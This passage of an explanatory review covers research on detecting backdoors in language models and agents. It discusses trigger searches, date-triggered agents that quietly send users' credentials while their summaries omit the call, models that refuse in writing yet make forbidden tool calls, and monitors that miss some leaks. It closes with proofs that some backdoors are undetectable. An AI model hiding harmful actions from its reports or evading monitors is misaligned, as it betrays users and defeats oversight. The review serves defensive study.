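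The team suggests that defenders could watch for unusual TruthfulQA scores. This would take few resources, but the researchers could see the shifts only because they had a matching clean model for each backdoored one, which the defender in their study lacks. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can compare it with the base model, but fine-tuning without a backdoor may also change the score, and a score ten points above the base model's could easily be mistaken for an improvement.

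### Weakness to ordinary jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models were much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, including ones unrelated to the trigger. In one Llama 3.1 model, half of the tokens they tried that were not planted as triggers disabled refusals on at least 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3 model that labels messages, 97% of randomly chosen tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe".

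The Qwen3 result is odd because the strongest backdoor of that kind mislabelled only 1% of harmful messages when the testers added nothing to them. The model in the search may have learned to respond to almost any strange addition instead of one word. Testing with a standard set of harmful messages would miss this, but a tester could expose it without access to the weights by adding random words to the same messages.

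According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, an earlier benchmark called BackdoorLLM also linked backdoors to jailbreaks, showing that even backdoors with a low success rate can make jailbreaks much more successful. Unusual vulnerability to jailbreaks is therefore suspicious in an assistant that is supposed to refuse harmful requests, but it would mean nothing in an "abliterated" model, which has no refusals left to bypass.

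### Three ways of searching for the trigger

The simplest search in ToxScreen tests a list of candidate triggers. The team took about 24,000 random tokens from a model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts at the position where the trigger belonged. They ranked the candidates by how often the target behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

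Unlike a real defender, the team had a list that was certain to include the trigger, and they knew where to put the trigger. Having such a list is only a small advantage when the trigger is one word, because a defender could test Llama 3.1's whole vocabulary with roughly five times the compute. If the trigger is a phrase of several words, no list of single tokens would contain it, although part of the phrase might be enough to activate the backdoor.

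The rankings also show why a high score alone is weak evidence. In the Qwen3 model where nearly every token changed the label, ranking first would mean very little. In another Qwen3 model backdoored to stop refusing, 344 candidates scored higher than the planted trigger.

The second method, gradient search, found strings that jailbroke the models, but it never recovered the planted trigger. The researchers then tried a version that also pushed the model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with refusal. This produced stronger jailbreaks, but the recovery rate was still 0%.

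For the third method, the team looked for a difference in how triggers and jailbreaks work inside the model. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal in the activations, θ the model's weights and x the input. The researchers consider the mixed second derivative:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

M describes how a small change in the input alters the refusal signal's sensitivity to the weights. Its size, σ₁, is the largest factor by which M can magnify such a change. For a candidate string c, the curvature score is the ratio:

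ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the request / σ₁ without it.

When a model refuses a request, the refusal signal depends strongly on the weights that produce refusals, and σ₁ is large. The team expected a planted trigger to bypass those weights and make σ₁ drop sharply, while an ordinary jailbreak would only weaken the signal. For example, if σ₁ fell from 10 to 2, ρ would be 0.2.

The results partly support this. Among candidates that produced the target behaviour at least 30% of the time, discarding those with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the unplanted strings but almost none of the planted triggers. According to the LessWrong post, combining the curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

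The gap between 42% and 0% overstates the curvature method's advantage, because that method picks strings from a list, whereas gradient search has to construct the trigger. The cut-off is also uncertain, since the preprint gives 0.70 in its description of the method but 0.80 in its results. At 42%, the curvature method still missed most triggers, even though the searchers knew the models' target behaviour. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract on the same project, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor.

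### Accidental triggers

The unplanted strings in these searches are accidental triggers, which produce the target behaviour although nobody trained the model to respond to them. They had already been a problem in the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024). The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

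The organisers gave each entry two scores from 0 to 1. The first measured how closely the model's output matched the target text when it received the entrant's strings, and the second measured how closely those strings resembled the planted triggers. The winning team scored 0.987 on the first and 0.167 on the second. Random sentences of a similar kind would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on resemblance, because unrelated texts share some words by chance. The winners could therefore make the model produce almost any target text without identifying the planted triggers.

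Maloyan and colleagues found a likely reason why searches miss planted triggers. A search stops when no small change improves its score, but slightly different strings often forced the target text better than the planted trigger did. A search that rewards only the target behaviour can therefore move past the planted trigger to another string. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) returned to the same task, and its best resemblance score was again about 0.17.

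A detector has to separate planted triggers from accidental ones for two reasons. First, clean models also have accidental triggers, so a detector that reported a backdoor whenever it found a string that forced a given output would flag nearly every model if its search were as strong as the winning one. Second, blocking an accidental trigger does not disable the backdoor, because the attacker's own trigger still works.

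Some accidental triggers work because they are naturally linked to the target behaviour. If that behaviour is a negative answer, the word "terrible" may produce it in any model. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a search must exclude tokens with a strong natural link to the target response. It also notes that none of the earlier trigger-search papers it reviews showed that their methods found the true trigger.

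Near-miss triggers fall between the two kinds. The ToxScreen team trained one Llama 3.1 model on several ways of referring to Joe Biden and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. These names had curvature scores as low as 0.14 to 0.22, so the model seems to have processed them as it would a planted trigger. Nobody planted them, but finding them would still lead a defender to the backdoor.

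### Does the defender have to know the objective?

Hughes and colleagues argue in their post that nobody can defend against a "good" backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. They call a backdoor good if it preserves the model's abilities and reasonable behaviour, since a model that failed ordinary checks would never go into use.

Their first premise is that every language model already contains a practically endless number of behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, if a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a text, the model answers in Spanish. The phrase switches on a particular behaviour, much as a trigger does, but nobody minds. A detector that looked for every such link would raise countless false alarms, so the defender needs to know which behaviours are harmful.

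This is a good objection to a detector that treats all conditional behaviour alike, but there are other ways to tell the cases apart. One is to check whether the trigger describes its effect, as "Respond Spanish:" does. The nine Latin tokens that make Gaperon-8B switch to French don't, which is suspicious even if switching to French is harmless. Bullwinkel and colleagues also designed their scanner to work without advance knowledge of the target behaviour.

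The second premise is that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present. The authors call their conclusion almost tautological, because you can't find something that leaves no trace if you don't know what you are looking for. The ToxScreen models that disparage one famous person come closest to this. They almost never show the behaviour on other topics, and a search for suspicious words finds nothing. A tester who asked about thousands of public figures might include the right one, but would also have to notice that the tone of one answer was unusual.

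The premise is close to true by definition for tests of inputs and outputs, but the weights or activations may still contain traces of a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues' detector finds evidence there without knowing the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites an auditing exercise with similar results. Questioning the models directly never revealed their hidden objectives under realistic conditions, but tools that examined internal activity could recover them.

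The benchmark can't settle the matter because many of its backdoors are not good in the authors' sense. They left traces by changing TruthfulQA scores and making models easier to jailbreak. The authors can reply that a more careful attacker would avoid these side effects, but the benchmark contains few backdoors of that kind. Knowing the objective is also far from enough, since entrants in the 2023 competition had the exact target texts and still couldn't find the planted triggers.

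If the argument is even partly right, published detection rates hold only for the kinds of behaviour tested, because a detector that checks for particular behaviours can only find backdoors that produce them. If a defender's list covered half of all attacks and the detector caught 88% of those, the overall detection rate would be 44%. An experiment that planted only behaviours from the list would still measure 88%.

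### Simply trained backdoors and published detection rates

Hughes and colleagues also doubt that their models resemble a serious attack. They made them by cheap fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour, and they think it unlikely that anyone would deploy a model with such visible side effects. They are less worried about fixed trigger words than about triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation, such as whether it is in a test or in real use.

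This makes a method's failure on the benchmark more informative than its success. A method that can't find a one-word trigger in a crudely trained model will probably do no better against a careful attacker, but one that succeeds may only be detecting the damage that crude training causes.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested how much a detector's success depends on how researchers plant the backdoors. They ran three leading detectors on text classifiers, first with backdoors planted in the usual way and then with two variations in training strength. Both variations made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. On one dataset, a detector's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, so a perfect score can depend on a choice that the attacker controls. The experiments covered only one small model and two datasets, so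 they don't show how far detection rates would fall for today's language models.

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a much larger study covering more than 30,000 models, found the same weakness in detectors that need no clean data. These detectors had strong reported results but failed on most pre-trained models.

These doubts apply less to attackers who don't need to pass a careful audit. Many people download models uploaded by individuals, and few of them have a matching clean model or run 24,000 candidate tokens through 150 prompts, so even a crude backdoor could go unnoticed. A detector that catches only crude backdoors would still be useful to them.

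## A backdoored agent whose written answers look normal

An agent is a language model that can take actions as well as write text. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests, such as a command to run or a file to send, that the software around the model carries out. The user often reads only the agent's final summary of its work. If a trigger adds a harmful tool call but leaves that summary unchanged, a test that grades only the summary will not detect the backdoor.

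*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies six backdoored agents that do software tasks by running commands. The agents are versions of two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their trigger is the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. Once the date reaches a chosen year, the agent makes the call needed for the user's request and another that sends the user's credentials to an outsider. None of the experiments involved a real system.

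The team gave each agent 1,000 requests with the trigger and the same 1,000 without it. The attack success rate was between 99.6% and 99.9%, and the false trigger rate was at most 0.6%. When the model always chose its most probable next token, none of the replies mentioned the extra call. The unmodified models mentioned the call in over 90% of their replies when shown the same call and its result. The check looked for an identifying string from the call, so it could have missed a vaguer mention.

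On most benchmarks, these agents scored about the same as controls that the team fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. Across 18 tests, the backdoored 8B agents averaged 55.4% to 56.1%, and their control averaged 56.0%. On TruthfulQA, they scored 55.1% to 56.4%, and the control scored 55.3%. The unmodified model had scored 67.0%, so ordinary fine-tuning caused the drop. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, the backdoored agents did slightly better than the controls.

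Some individual scores did differ. The backdoored 8B agents scored 6 to 8 points below their control on BBQ, a test of social bias, but the team had only one control of each size and could not rule out chance. On a programming test, the backdoored 4B agents scored 29.4% to 34.0%, close to the unmodified model's 34.3%. The 4B control, which had no backdoor, scored 11.1%, so a tester who treated a drop in score as a sign of tampering would have suspected the control.

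### Grading the reply and grading the actions

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what a grader misses when it reads only the user's request and the final reply. The test used a simulated customer-support desk. Each faulty run was a copy of a correct run with one error inserted, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. For any grader, the measure was:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their correct originals flagged).

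If the error leaves the reply unchanged, the grader receives the same text both times and Δ is zero. A 14-billion-parameter language model flagged 34% to 76% of such errors, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. When Mohammadi showed it every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these errors and none of 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply itself, where it missed most invented promises to the customer. An evaluation therefore needs to grade the reply and the actions separately.

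In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) graded tool calls and written answers separately, applying fixed rules to each call and checking the final message for a refusal. All six models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes refused a harmful request in writing while making the forbidden call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt contained explicit safety reminders. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests that five open models had refused in ordinary chat. When the models had tools, 10% to 52% of the matching requests led to an unsafe call. Neither team had planted a backdoor, so a mismatch between words and actions is not enough to identify one.

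### Monitoring tool calls at run time

Pallakonda and colleagues' first defence inspects each call before it runs. A small classifier with 66 million parameters takes about 4 milliseconds to rate the call as safe, warning or critical. Critical calls go to a larger language model, the judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request warrants the call. The defender needs to see the calls and the conversation, but not the agent's weights.

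The team tested the monitor on 10,007 commands, of which 3,181 were malicious:

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Harmless calls flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |

The team recommends the 2B judge. At its false-alarm rate, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would cause about 17 false alarms. The delay would probably be shorter in normal use than in the test, because only about 16% of harmless calls would go to the judge. In the test, the share was 42.9% because almost a third of the calls were malicious.

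The smallest judge cleared two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged. In both cases, the user had asked about credentials for the same kind of storage service, which made the call look relevant.

The perfect detection rate was measured on a single malicious command, repeated in 3,181 conversations. That command was not in the classifier's training data, which is encouraging, but the test shows only that the surrounding conversation rarely affects detection, not how many other malicious commands the monitor would catch.

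Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar monitor, tested on more varied actions: a two-stage check for the company's coding agent. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, but missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of missed leaks from 1.8% to 5.7%. *SilentCall*'s larger judges showed no such trade-off, perhaps because they had only one malicious command to recognise.

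Anthropic's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text. The developers removed that text so that the agent could not sway the verdict with a persuasive justification. This design is also suited to monitoring a backdoored agent whose replies don't mention the harmful call, because the monitor reads the call itself.

Human testers missed most dangerous commands in a study by Anthropic, although careful human review could in principle replace the monitor. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests for approval. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic sells the product, but its finding is consistent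 with *SilentCall*, which describes how users stop checking an agent that has been reliable.

The monitors in *SkillHarm* (2026) did worse. They missed 4% to 44% of successful attacks and blocked 14% to 42% of runs in which no attack succeeded.

A monitor can also miss harm done through permitted actions. Anthropic's monitor lets the agent edit files in the user's project without a check, so it would not stop a backdoored agent from writing insecure code there. Checking calls one at a time can miss a harmful sequence whose individual steps look harmless. Because a monitor checks only the agent's actions, it gives no warning of a backdoor until the trigger appears.

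### Sampling at high temperature

The second method looks for the malicious call before anyone deploys the model, without using the trigger. It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of the next token. If the model gives token w the score z(w), the probability of choosing it at temperature T is:

p(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Near T = 0, the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Raising T makes unlikely tokens more common. Suppose that a model has to choose between ending its turn and starting a malicious call, and that at T = 1 the odds against the call are 999 to 1. At T = 2, the odds shrink to their square root, about 32 to 1, and the chance of the call rises from 0.1% to 3%.

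Pallakonda and colleagues sampled their agents at several temperatures on ordinary requests without the trigger. At temperature 0, the malicious call appeared in at most 0.6% of the answers, and one agent never produced it in 1,000 requests. At temperature 2, it appeared in 2.06% to 4.12%. The two controls never produced it in 12,000 trials, so their true rate is below 0.025% with 95% confidence. The team flags a model if the call appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 samples, and this rule separated all six backdoored agents from the controls.

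Anyone who can run the weights can do this test, and it takes little compute. At a rate of 2.06%, about 145 samples give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once.

Recognising a malicious call is harder. The team searched for a string they already knew, but a real defender would need something like the run-time classifier, which the team suggests but did not test on other calls. If each of 3,000 samples contained one harmless call and the classifier's 16.35% false-alarm rate still applied, it would flag about 490 harmless calls, whereas the agent that leaked least produced 62 malicious calls in 3,000 samples. Adding the 2B judge would reduce the false alarms to about 52, few enough for a person to read, and a recurring destination would stand out.

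The method would miss a backdoor that is much less likely to activate without its trigger. In the two-option example, odds of a billion to one against the call at T = 1 become about 32,000 to one at T = 2, so 3,000 samples would have only a 9% chance of revealing it. Sampling at ordinary temperatures can reveal very little, as Haselhorst and colleagues found with their Harry Potter model at T = 1.

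### Auditing the distribution of weights

The third method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the base model it came from. Fine-tuning always changes the weights, so the question is whether they have changed more than honest fine-tuning would explain. The team measured the change with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = the largest value of |F(x) − G(x)| over all x,

where F(x) is the share of the base model's weights that are no greater than x, and G(x) is the same share for the suspect. They calculated D for each table of weights they examined and kept the largest result.

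For the 4B model, D was 0.0067 with the backdoor and 0.0030 for the control, a ratio of 2.20. For the 8B model, the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280, a ratio of 1.46. The clean 8B control had moved about four times as far from its base as the backdoored 4B model, so no single cut-off for D would work for both sizes, and the auditor needs a matching control for every suspect model.

Part of the gap came from longer training. When the researchers compared models after the same number of training steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 for the 4B model and 1.25 for the 8B model, which put the 8B model below their suggested cut-off of 1.3. They also compared activations on 500 prompts without the trigger. On that measure, the 8B model's ratio was 1.20, above the cut-off of 1.15, but the 4B model's was only 1.04. An auditor would have needed both measures to flag both models.

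These results don't provide a false-alarm rate. There was only one control for each size, so nobody knows how much two training runs without a backdoor would differ by chance. The team also chose the cut-offs after seeing the data.

Access to the publisher's training method and data is a bigger obstacle. The auditor has to train the control with the same method, which the publisher may misreport. In the experiment, the control also learned from the same clean conversations as the backdoored agents. A model-sharing site that had the publisher's full training data could search it directly for malicious calls.

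Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that needs no control and combines weight analysis with several other checks. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

### What to log, and which conditions to vary

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording everything the agent receives, including the system prompt, along with each tool call, its result, and the grader's input and decision. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, gives its automated reviewers transcripts with system and user messages, tool calls and the responses to them. Without the system prompt, a log of a *SilentCall* agent would show a leak but not its cause, because the date in that prompt is the only difference between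 the requests that lead to a leak and those that don't.

Attempted calls should count even if a safeguard blocks them. Cartagena and Teixeira graded each call before any blocking and found that active blocking did not detectably reduce how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

If the trigger is a year and every test takes place before it, even complete logs contain no sign of the backdoor. Random tests might include a rare trigger string by luck, but ordinary requests do not contain the trigger year until that year begins, after which almost all of them do. An agent's long record of reliable work is therefore no evidence of how it will behave after the date changes.

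Filtering inputs is a poor defence against such a trigger. The filter in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) compares each request with a list of candidate triggers, so the defender must already suspect the right one. If the list included the current year, the filter would block nearly every request. Removing the date would interfere with legitimate work, such as checking when a security certificate expires. Other ordinary details can also serve as triggers, such as the user's location, network address and language in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026).

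A date is much easier to vary in a test than to filter out. A tester who ran the same few requests with the system date set to each of the next 20 years would almost certainly activate the *SilentCall* backdoor, and would see it by reading the tool calls. Testing is harder when a trigger combines several details. With 10 years, 50 locations and 20 languages, testing each value separately takes 80 settings, but testing every combination takes 10,000.

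Pallakonda and colleagues propose stress tests that vary the context, tools and temperature, and concentrate on settings where the agent's behaviour begins to shift. How to build such tests is still an open question. A backdoor that responds only to an exact combination of conditions might produce no gradual shift for the tests to follow.

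## A proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

Every detection method described so far misses some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no practical method can detect certain backdoors, as long as some well-known mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers assume.

The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, then approves or rejects the loan. The bank tests it on a private set of applications, finds it accurate and starts using it. But the company has kept a secret key. With the key, it can work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that makes the classifier approve it. The company then sells this service to people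 whose applications would otherwise be rejected.

In the experiments described in earlier sections, the trigger was a string, date or topic that anyone who learned it could use. In the bank's case, the change that triggers the backdoor may differ between applications, and working it out may require the key.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues compare two training algorithms. The honest one, Train, takes a set of examples and returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1, such as "approve" or "reject". The dishonest one, Backdoor, returns a classifier h̃ and a key. A further algorithm, Activate, uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which:

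h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

A test, A, is any procedure that examines a classifier and answers "backdoored" or "clean". Its advantage is:

|Pr[A(h̃) = "backdoored"] − Pr[A(h) = "backdoored"]|.

A coin toss has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has one of 1. Microsoft's scanner had an advantage of 0.88 in its fixed-output task, where it flagged 88% of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are both defined in terms of a security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. Cryptographers call this relation between h and h̃ computational indistinguishability. A tester with unlimited time could try every possible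 input, so the guarantee covers only tests that someone could feasibly run.

Triggered inputs must therefore be extremely rare in normal data. Suppose a share p of the bank's ordinary applications happened to activate the backdoor and got a wrong answer as a result. The classifier would be less accurate than an honestly trained one by p, and the bank could measure that gap with roughly 1/p² applications, or about 10,000 if p were 1%. This test would be efficient unless p were negligible, so an undetectable backdoor can have almost no effect on accuracy on normal data.

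### The black-box theorem and digital signatures

A digital signature shows that a message came from a particular sender. The sender has a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check a signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the signing key, even after seeing many signatures on other messages.

The researchers' first backdoor treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoored classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original classifier. The two classifiers therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and anyone who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature.

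It follows that every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient test of inputs and outputs can distinguish from the honest one. This black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the key, a tester can't find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree.

Such an input is hard to find even for a tester who has all the weights, so reconstructing the trigger is infeasible. The backdoor itself can still be detected, because the classifier contains a signature check that has no legitimate purpose and that this construction does not hide. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the check as easy to discover by white-box inspection. An auditor who found it could reject the model without activating the backdoor.

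### Non-replicability

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler backdoor that uses no cryptography. An input activates it by passing n yes-or-no checks, which a random input does with probability 2⁻ⁿ. When n = 100, that is about one in 10³⁰, so random testing has almost no chance of finding an input that activates the backdoor. But anyone who reads the network, or collects enough triggered inputs, can work out the checks and use the backdoor.

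The signature version prevents this because it is non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The formal definition compares an outsider who has only the backdoored model with one who can also request triggered versions of many inputs. The second outsider's chance of producing a new triggered input must be at most negligibly higher than the first's.

The definition has to be a comparison because even classifiers without a backdoor have adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a wrong answer. Outsiders can often find these, so a definition requiring that they find none would be impossible to satisfy.

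In the bank's case, a customer who bought one altered application could not use it to alter a friend's. This protects the attacker's business and means the bank learns little from the altered applications it catches. However, the model has to contain the verification key, which is enough to recognise a valid signature, so a bank with access to the weights could run the same check on incoming applications and refuse any that passed.

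### The white-box theorem

For two kinds of small network, the researchers proved that even a tester with every weight and all the training data cannot detect the backdoor. One kind uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The training program draws a large set of random numbers, uses them to convert each input into m features, and then learns only how much weight to give each feature. The finished classifier is:

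h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ),

where the sum runs over the m features. Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), bᵢ is a random shift, and wᵢ is a learned weight.

The dishonest trainer runs the correct algorithm on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. The trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern that depends on the key. Because of this pattern, adding the key to an input flips the sign of practically every feature, which changes the answer. To anyone without the key, the numbers look like ordinary Gaussian noise.

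The proof shows that a working detector would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Suppose you had a batch of numbers and wanted to know whether they were Gaussian noise or contained the pattern. You could finish the training with them and run the detector on the resulting classifier. If the detector could recognise backdoored classifiers, its result would reveal whether the numbers contained the pattern. Bruna and colleagues had already shown that telling the two apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

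One of the lattice problems is to approximate the length of the shortest step between two grid points, and the other is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of these problems has no efficient quantum algorithm that works on every lattice. The assumption concerns arbitrary lattices, not just those with a special structure. If it were false, the theorem would no longer be supported, but a defender would still have to build the detector.

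The other kind of network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and its hidden weights are also random. The proof for this network relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the task of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy measurements. The researchers link sparse PCA to the planted clique problem, the task of finding a group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden in a random network.

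Both theorems apply to learning methods that their users might consider safe. For example, a client could demand a training algorithm designed to resist adversarial examples and still receive a backdoored model that no efficient test could distinguish from a resistant one. This makes it hard to certify that a model from an untrusted trainer has no adversarial examples.

The Fourier backdoor is easy to replicate, however, because the change is the same for every input. Anyone who saw an application before and after the change could subtract the original from the changed version to get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural learning method can be both non-replicable and undetectable by white-box tests.

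Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the Fourier case, an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better than the attacker's. So although the backdoor is undetectable, it gives its owner no real advantage over anyone who looks for ordinary adversarial examples. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, tested a toy-scale version. They warn that the hardness results may not apply at such small sizes, and that repeated use of one key could leave a pattern in input logs.

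Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem covers deeper networks and does give the attacker an advantage. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Such a network contains pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can find them. A dishonest trainer can choose the matrix in a way that lets them construct such a partner for any input. This matrix is statistically so close to an honest one that even a tester with unlimited computing power could tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing, and that margin shrinks as the layer compresses the input more.

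Here the key makes the network treat two dissimilar inputs as nearly the same, rather than changing its answer with a tiny alteration as in the bank example. This could cause a false match in a system that compares images, for example. The authors also see a legitimate use, since a trainer could reveal such a pair to prove who made a model.

### What the theorems leave open for large language models

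The black-box theorem covers any classifier, however large. Nobody has proved a comparable white-box theorem for language models trained in the usual way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why the 2022 proof does not carry over to pre-trained models. First, the proof compares the suspect weights with a known random distribution, whereas a pre-trained model's weights come from long training and follow no known formula. Second, the proof deals with a single layer, so it does not have to follow a signal through many interdependent layers.

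*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes an earlier attempt to extend the result to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. No efficient search can find an input that activates the backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the construction does not fully hide that the backdoor exists.

Kalavasis and colleagues obtained white-box undetectability for a class of language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code does not reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. The theorem also requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs, so it does not compare backdoored models with the models people actually train.

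Nothing in the 2022 paper suggests that backdoors planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples are undetectable, so its proofs are compatible with the success of detectors such as Microsoft's.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who only poison labels can't achieve one kind of cryptographic protection. The proof treats the attacker's training run as a learning algorithm. If training on m examples, each marked as triggered or not, teaches a model the rule for recognising a trigger, a defender with m such examples can repeat the training and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples, poisoned training can't teach it to the attacker's model either.

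Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same general form, each with a secret key. One rule was learnable, and the attacker's success rose together with the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule. The other was cryptographically hard to learn, and both the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction stayed at chance.

This result assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. It doesn't help a defender who has never seen one. Kaneko stresses that the theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. The theorem also doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the weights directly or controls the random numbers, as the dishonest trainers in the 2022 paper do.

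Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a statistical limit on detection in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They showed that no universal detector can work without assumptions about the attacker, except when there are very few possible data values. Every successful detector must therefore rely on some assumption about the attack, whether or not its designers state it. This supports a weaker form of Hughes and colleagues' claim that a defender has to know the attacker's objective. The defender needs some knowledge, but it could be about how the attacker planted the backdoor instead of what the backdoor does. Pichler and colleagues add that their theorem does not rule out detection in specific scenarios.

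### Persistence under gradient descent

A cautious client might fine-tune a purchased model in the hope of damaging any backdoor it contains. Fine-tuning normally uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights w to reduce a measure of error ℓ:

new w = w − η∇ℓ(w).

The gradient ∇ℓ(w) measures how much the error would change with a small change in each weight, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If the gradient is zero, the weights don't change.

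Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into another of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same answers and has a gradient of zero for every measure of error. The new network has enough redundancy that slightly changing any single weight does not affect its output. Since the gradient consists of the effects of changing one weight at a time, every part of it is zero. Gradient descent therefore cannot alter the network, including any backdoor in it.

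A client who tried to fine-tune the network would probably notice that it cannot learn anything new, because the error would never fall. The theorem also covers only gradient descent, not methods that change many weights at once in other ways.

The signature backdoor can survive further training less conspicuously. Ordinary training data contains no valid signatures, so the signature check never affects the model's answers during fine-tuning, and gradient descent gets no signal to change it while the rest of the model can learn as usual. The researchers say that most natural versions of their signature backdoor persist this way, but they leave open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training.

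### Verified training and randomised evaluation

If inspecting the finished model cannot show whether it has a backdoor, the client can try to check how the trainer produced it. Cryptographers have developed proofs that let a weak computer confirm that a powerful one carried out a long calculation correctly. A trainer could supply such a proof with the model.

In the white-box construction, however, the trainer performs every step correctly and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. The proof would have to cover those numbers too, or the client would have to supply them. Several servers could also generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one is honest. Producing the proof also takes much more work than the training itself. More fundamentally, verification only helps clients who know exactly which training procedure they want. Many hire an outside company for its expertise,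 and then there is no agreed procedure to check against.

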